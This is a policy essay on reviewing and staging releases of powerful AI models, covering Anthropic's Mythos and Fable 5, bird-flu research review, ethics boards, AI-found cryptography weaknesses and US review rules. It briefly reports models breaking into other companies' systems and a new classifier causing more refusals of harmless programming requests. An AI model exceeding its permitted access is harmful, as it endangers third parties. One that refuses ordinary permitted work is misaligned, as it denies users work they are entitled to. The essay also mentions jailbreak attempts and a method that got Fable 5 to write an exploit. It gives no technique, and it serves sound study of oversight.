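Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes finding a vulnerability from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack).

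There was strong evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap in exploitation ability. Epoch combined about 15 sets of hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, but they used either an early version of Mythos Preview or tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. OpenAI's general release of GPT-5.5 in April therefore gave users less of Mythos Preview's ability than it first appeared.

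Epoch was less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities in May were 262% above the 2025 average. But the partners had also started spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code, and Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Its main advantages in finding vulnerabilities were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

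The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, based on direct access to the model, also reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Anthropic's reason for restricting the model was therefore sound with respect to exploitation, the skill that matters more to an attacker.

### Fable 5 and its recall

The next stage came on 9 June, nine weeks after the first, when Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and separate AI systems called classifiers passed its risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into other models. Claude Mythos 5 was for the Glasswing partners and had no cybersecurity classifiers.

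Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed safeguards strong enough for general access. Its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Tests had been under way for weeks. Outside hackers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though UK AISI had made progress toward one in a short first attempt. Outsiders could not tell what had changed in that week, though the earlier statement may simply have been cautious.

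Three days after the launch, the US government imposed its export ban, which required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both models from everyone. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source who said the company had 90 minutes to do so. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code exploiting one of them.

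Anthropic thought this was a poor reason for a recall. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

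The episode shows that being able to withdraw a model makes a false approval less harmful but also makes a false refusal easier. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, its customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks over something an attacker could already do.

### Who decided, and who could check

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| What widened at each stage | The size of the model | The group of users, then the uses allowed |
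| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic at first, then increasingly the US government |
| Who could test the withheld model | Four partner groups | Glasswing partners and UK AISI |
| When others caught up | 4 to 7 months | About 5 weeks for one closed rival, by one account |
| Could access be withdrawn | No | Yes |

OpenAI could decide each of GPT-2's stages by itself because no government was much interested. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic needed official approval even to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The US order on advanced AI includes a similar step for "trusted partners".

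In both cases, outsiders had trouble checking the reasons. Anyone could examine the smaller GPT-2 models, but the public had no version of Mythos Preview to try. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model while telling people "you can't evaluate it yourself". Anthropic partly dealt with this by publishing digital fingerprints of its reports on unfixed flaws. Once a report is public, anyone can check it against its fingerprint to confirm that the company did not make up the finding afterwards. This can prove that a flaw was real, but not that an older model would have missed it.

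Estimates of how quickly others caught up with Mythos Preview vary. In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for security work, was as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind on hacking, as AISI estimated in July, an open equivalent would have been due between August and November. Maintainers who patched their software in the summer probably made good use of the head start, but those who waited until winter may have missed it.

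### Objections to choosing a few users first

Early partners gain an advantage over everyone else. A security company with access to Mythos Preview can offer its customers a service that a smaller rival can't, and a bank in the programme used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic's best reply is that flaws in software from Apple or the Linux Foundation affect billions of people, so fixing them protects many who never see the model. This is a good defence of choosing companies whose code other people rely on, but a weaker one of choosing a bank that mainly protects itself, unless the bank's failure would spread. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the best security tools, but in June it was serving about 200 organisations. In October it introduced three levels of access that qualifying security professionals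 can apply for, which is fairer than making them wait for an invitation.

A developer that chooses who gets early access to a model also chooses many of the people who first evaluate it. OpenAI had to approve each partner's research on GPT-2. Many of the early accounts of Mythos Preview came from companies that had received free access, including Amazon and Google, which are major investors in Anthropic. Yet the report that led to Fable 5's recall came from Amazon, and one of the least flattering published results came from curl's maintainers. Testers chosen by a developer can therefore be honest, but the developer could still leave out those it expects to be difficult. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind. That body could also choose the testers.

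Finally, withholding a model is good publicity. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which made copying it more attractive. Shevlane notes that it is hard for a developer to warn about a new ability without also claiming credit for inventing it. Some people in the security industry dismissed the Mythos announcement as marketing for the same reason. Epoch's review shows that the publicity and the danger could both be real, so suspecting that a developer wants publicity doesn't settle whether it should withhold a model.

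Developers could answer this objection better by announcing beforehand what evidence would lead them to widen access or stop. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. Anthropic said in April that a general release would depend on better safeguards, but it did not name a test the safeguards had to pass.

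## How dangerous research has been reviewed

Nobody can withdraw a dangerous scientific result once people have read it, and the same is true of a model's weights once they are published. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw Fable 5 three days after its launch. Several laboratories also often work on the same scientific problem, and any of them can publish. Scientists and governments have faced these problems for much longer than AI developers have, and they have tried both single reviewers and many.

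### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made H5N1 bird flu, or a hybrid containing its key surface protein, spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to the journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*.

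The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011, the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. It proposed sharing those details privately with researchers and health officials who needed them. The board could only advise, but the government agreed with it and the journals held the papers back.

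In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, and they reached the opposite conclusion, favouring publication of both papers in full after a delay. Health officials could use the mutations to recognise dangerous strains in the wild, and the participants saw no practical way to share the details with the right people in every country and nobody else.

The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after the first recommendation.

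New evidence partly explains the reversal. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, though early accounts had led many people to assume they had. The board also heard more about how the mutations could help with surveillance, and concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse. Partial publication, the compromise the board had recommended in December, was also no longer an option, because by March there was still no system for sharing the unpublished parts.

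The two groups also had different members. The WHO meeting included both lead researchers, the directors of several flu laboratories, and representatives of the funders, the journals and countries that had supplied virus samples. These people knew the most about flu, but many had an interest in publication. The American board's members came from a wider range of fields, including biosecurity, and had less to gain from publication. One of them, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, later complained to NIH that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. The complaint was plausible because NIH had funded the research and ran the board's office, but the new evidence could have changed members' minds without any pressure.

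The second vote shows how much the decision rule can matter. Exactly two-thirds of the voters supported publishing Fouchier's paper, which was enough for a simple majority but would have failed under a three-quarters rule. In December, full publication would have required ignoring the board, whatever voting rule it used.

Only the Dutch government had clear legal power over Fouchier's paper, and it insisted that he needed an export licence to send it abroad. He objected, then applied, and received one in April. Neither the Dutch nor the American government could control research in other countries. In 2013, a Chinese team led by Chen Hualan published its own experiments with hybrids of bird flu and human flu, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs.

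Flu researchers did coordinate on their own for a while. In January 2012, 39 of them, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, but the pause lasted a year. This was close to the principle of conformity described earlier, because researchers who thought the work was safe still agreed to wait.

### Reviewing the experiment instead of the paper

By the time the board saw the bird-flu papers, the viruses already existed, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The United States has since moved the main review earlier. Under a 2024 policy, scientists must identify risky experiments before starting them, their institution must confirm the assessment, and the funding agency must approve the work. The most dangerous experiments also need approval from the agency's parent department. This is a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, because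 a refusal at any level stops the work.

On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an order on dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a germ more harmful or better at spreading. The order ended federal funding for such work in countries including China and Iran, and paused funding for it in the US until a stricter policy was ready. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

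The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and the office missed that deadline. Scientists therefore faced a pause with a broad definition of dangerous work and no finished procedure for deciding what fell under it. Such a pause prevents false approvals of federally funded experiments, but it also causes false refusals when it stops vaccine or surveillance work by mistake.

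The order works mainly by threatening to withhold funding, so it has much less effect on privately funded laboratories. It asked officials for a strategy to deal with those laboratories, including proposals for new laws if necessary. Most AI developers also pay for their own research, so a threat to withdraw grants would hardly affect them.

### From many ethics boards to one

Much of American medical research has moved from having many boards review each study to having one. An ethics board has to approve most federally funded studies on people, and a study at forty hospitals used to need approval from up to forty boards. In January 2018, NIH began requiring a single board for most of the multi-site studies it funds. A broader federal rule followed in January 2020.

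Local boards often disagreed about identical studies. Green, Lowery and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had sought approval for one observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted it from review, 31 gave it a quick review, ten gave it a full review and one refused it as too risky. Approval took from 52 to 798 days, and staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process. Twelve boards asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of those boards insisted on them.

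These boards applied the same federal rules, so their disagreements look much like those of the two NeurIPS committees. But a refusal removed only one clinic from the study. If each of 43 boards had an independent one-in-43 chance of refusing and could block the whole study, at least one would block it 64% of the time.

The best early evidence on time and cost comes from the National Cancer Institute, which set up a central board for its trials in 2001. Wagner, Murray and colleagues found in 2010 that sites using the board completed review about 34 days faster than other sites and saved about six hours of staff time per study. Each initial review cost $717 less. Running the board still cost the institute about $55,000 a month more than all the sites saved, although the gap would narrow if more sites joined. Sites chose whether to take part, so some of the difference may be because better-organised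 hospitals were more likely to join.

The savings from the later national rules may be smaller. Even when an outside board reviews the study, hospitals still have to check their own staff's training, conflicts of interest and compliance with state law, and they need agreements with that board.

Evidence on the quality of reviews is much weaker. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that officials inspected few ethics boards and had not established how well boards protect the people in studies. A board that approves a study 34 days sooner might have read it more efficiently or less carefully, and readers can't tell which from the approval date.

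The reform also left researchers considerable influence over who reviews them. The lead institution usually proposes the single board, though the funding agency has to accept it. According to the GAO, independent boards, most of them commercial, handled 48% of reviews of experimental drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. In an undercover test the GAO described in 2009, investigators made up a surgical gel and a company, then sent a plan for a human trial to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. A sponsor who could try all three would have got approval, so requiring one board per study offers little protection unless somebody stops sponsors from trying boards until one approves.

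### Publication norms in AI

AI research has no counterpart to the biosecurity board or the ethics board that has general power over publication. After OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that the big technology companies helped found, began working with researchers on voluntary norms. It published six recommendations in 2021 in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*.

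The recommendations divide the work among three groups. Researchers should disclose more about their work and make it normal to discuss how others might use it. Heads of laboratories should consider harmful uses early in a project and praise staff who point them out. Conferences and journals should include these questions in peer review and set up a separate process for papers that may be dangerous.

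The Partnership's advice is sensible, especially the part about starting early, since a researcher who has spent a year on a paper will find it hard to shelve. But the Partnership can't make anyone follow it. A separate conference review also comes late, because AI researchers commonly put papers online before any conference has accepted them. Rejecting a paper at that point denies its authors some prestige but doesn't stop a reader from misusing it.

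The Partnership turned to models in 2023, with guidance that left release decisions to developers but recommended more safeguards for models that are more capable or more openly released. For the most capable models, it recommended starting with staged releases and restricted access.

### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

In 2026, AI models began finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Cryptographers normally publish attacks, because people come to trust a system after attempts to break it have failed. But publishing an attack on a widely used system could expose bank transactions and private messages before anyone can replace the system.

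Disclosure went smoothly in one early case. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and agreed with them on when to go public. The designers withdrew the scheme within 17 hours of the announcement in July. No working product depended on HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the attack without putting anybody's data at risk.

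Two later sets of discoveries overlapped in time, and news reports sometimes confused them.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | AI companies privately tell the US government about unexpectedly fast progress |
| October and November | Anthropic and then Google pause cryptography research, according to Reuters' sources |
| 16 November | Anthropic shows its results on lattice cryptography to several outside experts |
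| 30 November | Anthropic publishes those results, and the experts publish their assessment |
| 2 December | US agencies announce that AI companies have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
| 3 December | Britain's cybersecurity agency confirms that this is a separate discovery |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses and are withholding their methods |

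#### The results that Anthropic published

Lattice cryptography protects secrets with hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. NIST, the US standards agency, chose it for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic's main result was a quantum attack on the kind of lattice these standards use. As one measure of the problem's size grows, the attack slows down much less than cryptographers had expected of any attack.

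Anthropic took the results to the US government and to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 specialists from universities and industry (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack was far from breaking either standard. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the attack to succeed. The standards also keep the relevant measure fixed at 256 and get their extra strength in another way, so the attack's main advantage hardly applies to them.

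The group still expected others to improve the attack. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards and combining them with schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. Having reviewers with different blind spots helps for the same reason, since one may catch what another misses. The group also asked AI companies to publish which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they had tried, because outsiders need this information to judge how strongly a failed attack suggests that a system is secure.

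CIRG's experts advised on what the results meant, but Anthropic decided to publish them and CIRG had no power over that decision. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee announced the group but called it independent, and that its website had no explanation of how it chooses cases or whether it has formal authority. Several members are leading lattice researchers, and one, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped design both standards. Such people are the best judges of this kind of attack, but their reputations are also tied to its target. Because Anthropic published the papers, other cryptographers can check the group's conclusion, so its members' interests matter less.

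#### The results that stayed secret

The other discoveries affect cryptography that people use today. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They gave no details of the methods and did not name the affected systems.

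Other governments and outside experts had much less of a say. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but referred questions about the secrecy to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency.

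It is less clear who made the final decision in Washington. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had told the NSA and CAISI about their progress and that the administration then asked them to pause, but he could not establish whether all of them did. In a Reuters story, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Nobody has pointed to a legal order that required one. If Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic published its lattice papers during the pause.

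The same sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering future rules that might require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at any significant finding. Such rules would turn an informal consultation into something much closer to central review. In the early 1980s, American cryptographers could send papers to the NSA before publication under a voluntary scheme that later faded away. In the 1990s, the government tried to control the export of strong encryption and failed.

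#### Was secrecy the right choice?

Withholding the methods is easy to defend in the short run. A working attack on a widely used system would help criminals and spies immediately, while replacing the system takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in the first half of 2027. Britain wants the most important systems to move by the end of 2030, and American federal agencies have until 2035 to finish.

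The secret is unlikely to last that long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can, though it isn't clear from the joint statement whether they found the same ones. One of Reuters' sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead. VandeHei reports that the intelligence officials feared, among other things, that the work would be stolen, and the pause might still be worthwhile if it prevented that.

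The two companies also seem to disagree with parts of the government about further research. In their statement, they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. These positions are compatible if the government controls disclosure and lets the research continue, but not if it also stops the research.

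Announcing a weakness without saying where it was also caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a confusing week in which people speculated that common forms of encryption had failed completely. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the price of bitcoin plunged and that even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Rival researchers also learn from such a warning that there is something to find.

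Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST should speak for the government on such matters and that cryptographers should get briefings and permission to talk. There is good reason to involve someone besides the NSA, because an agency that breaks codes may have its own use for a secret weakness. But the NSA publicly urged operators of sensitive American networks to upgrade immediately, which suggests that it did not mainly want to keep exploiting old systems.

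Outside experts could have reviewed the secret findings under a confidentiality agreement, much as several had reviewed the lattice results for two weeks. But more readers would have raised the risk of a leak. Newspapers reported rumours of AI breakthroughs in cryptography two days before Anthropic published the lattice papers, although nobody has shown that a reviewer was the source.

### How far models resemble papers

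The biosecurity board's 2011 compromise failed because nobody could give the details to trusted scientists alone. AI developers can do something close to this with a hosted model by limiting who can use it, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. But if a developer wants to publish the weights, the reviewer faces the same choice the board did in March 2012, which is to allow release to everyone or to no one.

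Ethics boards are also a better precedent for reviewing hosted models than for reviewing open weights. A clinic could drop out of a study while the others continued, and a country can likewise refuse a hosted model for its own market, but no country can refuse published weights this way. For hosted models, differences between reviewers therefore mostly cause delays and annoy developers.

A paper is much easier to review than a model. The biosecurity board could read everything in the bird-flu papers, even if its members disagreed about how someone might use it. Testers can try only a small share of what a model might do, and users may find abilities that they never looked for. A few of the world's best cryptographers assessed one collection of theorems in fourteen days, but that is weak evidence that two weeks would be enough for a frontier model.

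The NSA's reported requests resemble the gain-of-function order more than the 2012 votes, since both are meant to control dangerous work before there is anything to publish. Such early control may suit AI better than a review just before launch, because a model can do damage before it launches, as the incidents of July 2026 showed. But a reviewer who intervenes that early has to guess what the research will find, and will sometimes stop work that would have helped defenders.

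## The US government's review and the bills that would replace it

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary US government review of new AI models before release. Under the order, the director of the NSA helps decide which models the government examines. The review is voluntary, but by the autumn some observers were describing it as licensing in practice. Members of Congress have since proposed three bills that would write a review into law.

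### The executive order, step by step

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about defending computer systems against AI-assisted hacking, but one section covers the release of new models. That section gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to design a review, with the NSA acting for Defense.

The agencies first had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model meets it, after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. A developer can ask whether a model qualifies while still building it.

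The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose them together, whereas Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public release.

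Under the section's last clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because another part of the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) identifies the instrument as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that a particular product needs an export licence.

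The order has several gaps. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from a think tank's staff, who want the tests to cover biological, chemical and nuclear risks and AI's ability to speed up AI research. They also want models that a company keeps for its own use to be tested. The order doesn't specify what a developer should do if the government finds a problem.

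The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a developer can decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find some risks. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could create a target for attackers. The order provided no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets.

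Thirty days is also long enough to do harm. In the earlier example, a first reviewer passed 760 safe models and 5 dangerous ones. Holding all of them for 30 days would do as much harm as about 62 false refusals. If a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the delay is worthwhile only if it stops at least one in eight of the dangerous models. The government may also use the time to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems, which would help even if every model were released on schedule.

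CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, runs a separate programme under voluntary agreements with five developers. The earliest agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the government access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results. Under the order, the centre's parent institute, NIST, has only a consulting role. The same model can therefore go through two federal reviews, but the agencies running them report to the same president.

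### The secret framework

On 3 August, two days after the deadline, a White House official said the government had finalized its voluntary AI safety tests, but gave no details of what they measure or who would receive the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

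The review applies only to closed models, according to an Axios report relayed in AFP's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). This exempts open-weight models, whose releases are the hardest to reverse. The best American open-weight model trailed the closed models by about six months in early December, so the administration may have thought open-weight models were too far behind to matter, but a model that arrives six months late can still be above the threshold.

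Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers saw the framework while open-source developers were mostly left out. Companies that know the rules can plan launches around them, an advantage newcomers lack. Groups from both the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

The non-profit Protect Democracy filed a records request and then sued to obtain the framework. In September, the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy is continuing the lawsuit. Its lead lawyer on the case, Deana El-Mallawany, argues that secret criteria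 invite corruption and make honest mistakes harder to catch.

The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass them and some questions might help attackers. But without revealing any test, it could publish who makes the decision, how long it can take and how a company can contest it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer may share them with foreign governments.

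### Whether review has become approval

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Conner also calls the system de facto licensing. Both descriptions conflict with the order's clause on licensing, so the evidence from actual releases matters.

The US government changed some releases in June. Its export order led to the recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. AFP reported that month that OpenAI was also keeping a limited release within the US (*OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026).

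All of this happened before the framework was final. Since August, Anthropic and OpenAI have launched several major models, and there is no public record of the government refusing or delaying any of them under the framework. The dispute over British testers affected who could examine new models, but the models still went on sale.

A licensing system requires a developer to wait for permission and punishes one that doesn't. The June order showed that the government could impose a heavy penalty after a launch. Since then, a developer would take a large risk by releasing a very capable hacking model without asking first, even if no law requires it to. "Approval in practice" is therefore a fair description for such models, but there is no good evidence that it applies to every frontier release.

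There may be no known refusals because every model passed, because developers fixed problems during the 30 days, or because they held back models they expected to fail. An informal system can produce any of these outcomes without leaving a public record. It also gives companies no written standard to meet and no obvious place to appeal. False refusals are especially hard to detect here, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill has little reason to complain in public.

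### The case for one national reviewer

A government agency can know things that no private tester does, such as how foreign intelligence services attack American networks and which weaknesses remain unfixed. The NSA knows both, so it can test whether a model would make those attacks easier. In the earlier comparison, one expert laboratory did as well as five ordinary reviewers and far better than five generalists. If such expertise is scarce, dividing it among several bodies could make all of them worse at reviewing models.

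A single reviewer would also apply one standard, and developers could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Testing at a single site leaves fewer places from which a dangerous model could escape.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to build an industry of private assessors from scratch. It suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. If each laboratory released four frontier models a year, one agency would review all 20, while five competing firms would review an average of four each and learn more slowly.

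The same commentary identifies a weakness in mandatory testing by CAISI. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the centre missed its deadline. The rule therefore depends on the centre having enough staff to finish testing on time, and CAISI's budget is small. A deadline could also give developers a reason to submit several models at once or answer questions slowly.

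### Separating the standard, the test and the decision

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and applies it. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous. Three departments develop the tests and set the threshold, and the NSA director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, designating a model, or both. On any reading, the NSA helps write the test and then has the most influence over the result.

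This could lead to errors even if everyone at the agency is honest. Suppose the NSA's tests measure how well a model attacks one kind of network, and a new model is much better at attacking another. The people who chose the tests are the least likely to notice what they leave out, and nobody outside the agency has both the access and the authority to check.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research and development centres, non-profit institutions that do long-term technical work for the government. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They already have secure facilities, cleared staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on money from the developers they assess. Government agencies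 would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use.

The proposal would protect well against capture by industry, but less well against political pressure. The Defense Department would designate the centres, and the NSA is part of the same department. A centre that relies on the department for most of its work may hesitate to embarrass it. The centres would also have to write some of their own tests to avoid missing the same problems the NSA misses.

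The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. At present, a hospital or power company can't check whether it qualifies for early access, and outsiders can't tell whether the government chose a partner for its importance or its connections.

Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, suggests opening the work to qualified private evaluators, partly because the government may not keep up with the number of new models. Choosing them would be contentious. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Hiring only people with no prior views on AI risk would exclude much of the expertise. Published rules on funding, conflicts of interest and technical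 skill would be a better test of independence.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate to have the government set binding standards and independent auditors test against them. They worry mainly about companies writing their own rules, while the Federation worries mainly about a government agency that nobody checks. The two proposals are compatible, because a law could have the government set the standards and someone else do the testing.

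### Three bills in Congress

By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Schiff | Trahan |
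| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Yes, through licensing | No |
| Who decides on release | The developer, but the Commerce Secretary can block it | The government, which must approve first | The developer, but the government can intervene |

An independent verification organization is a private assessor that the government licenses or recognizes. Two of the bills would give these organizations most of the work that the SAFE AI Act would give to government evaluators.

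#### The SAFE AI Act

Two Democrats and one Republican released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Because the evaluators would work for the government, developers would not choose them or pay them as clients.

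Testing models before companies use them internally would fill a gap in the executive order. Evaluators inside the company could also watch a model develop over months, whereas METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. But evaluators who work beside the company's staff every day could become more sympathetic to it. American regulators have long placed examiners inside large banks, and in 2009 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but they would have to learn each new company's systems.

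The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. This power is much broader than release review because the government could intervene before there was a finished model to test. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

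The bill's sponsors promise civil penalties, emergency powers and due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, regular testing would not start until the middle of 2028. Developers could release several models in that time, since Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026.

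#### The MONITOR Act

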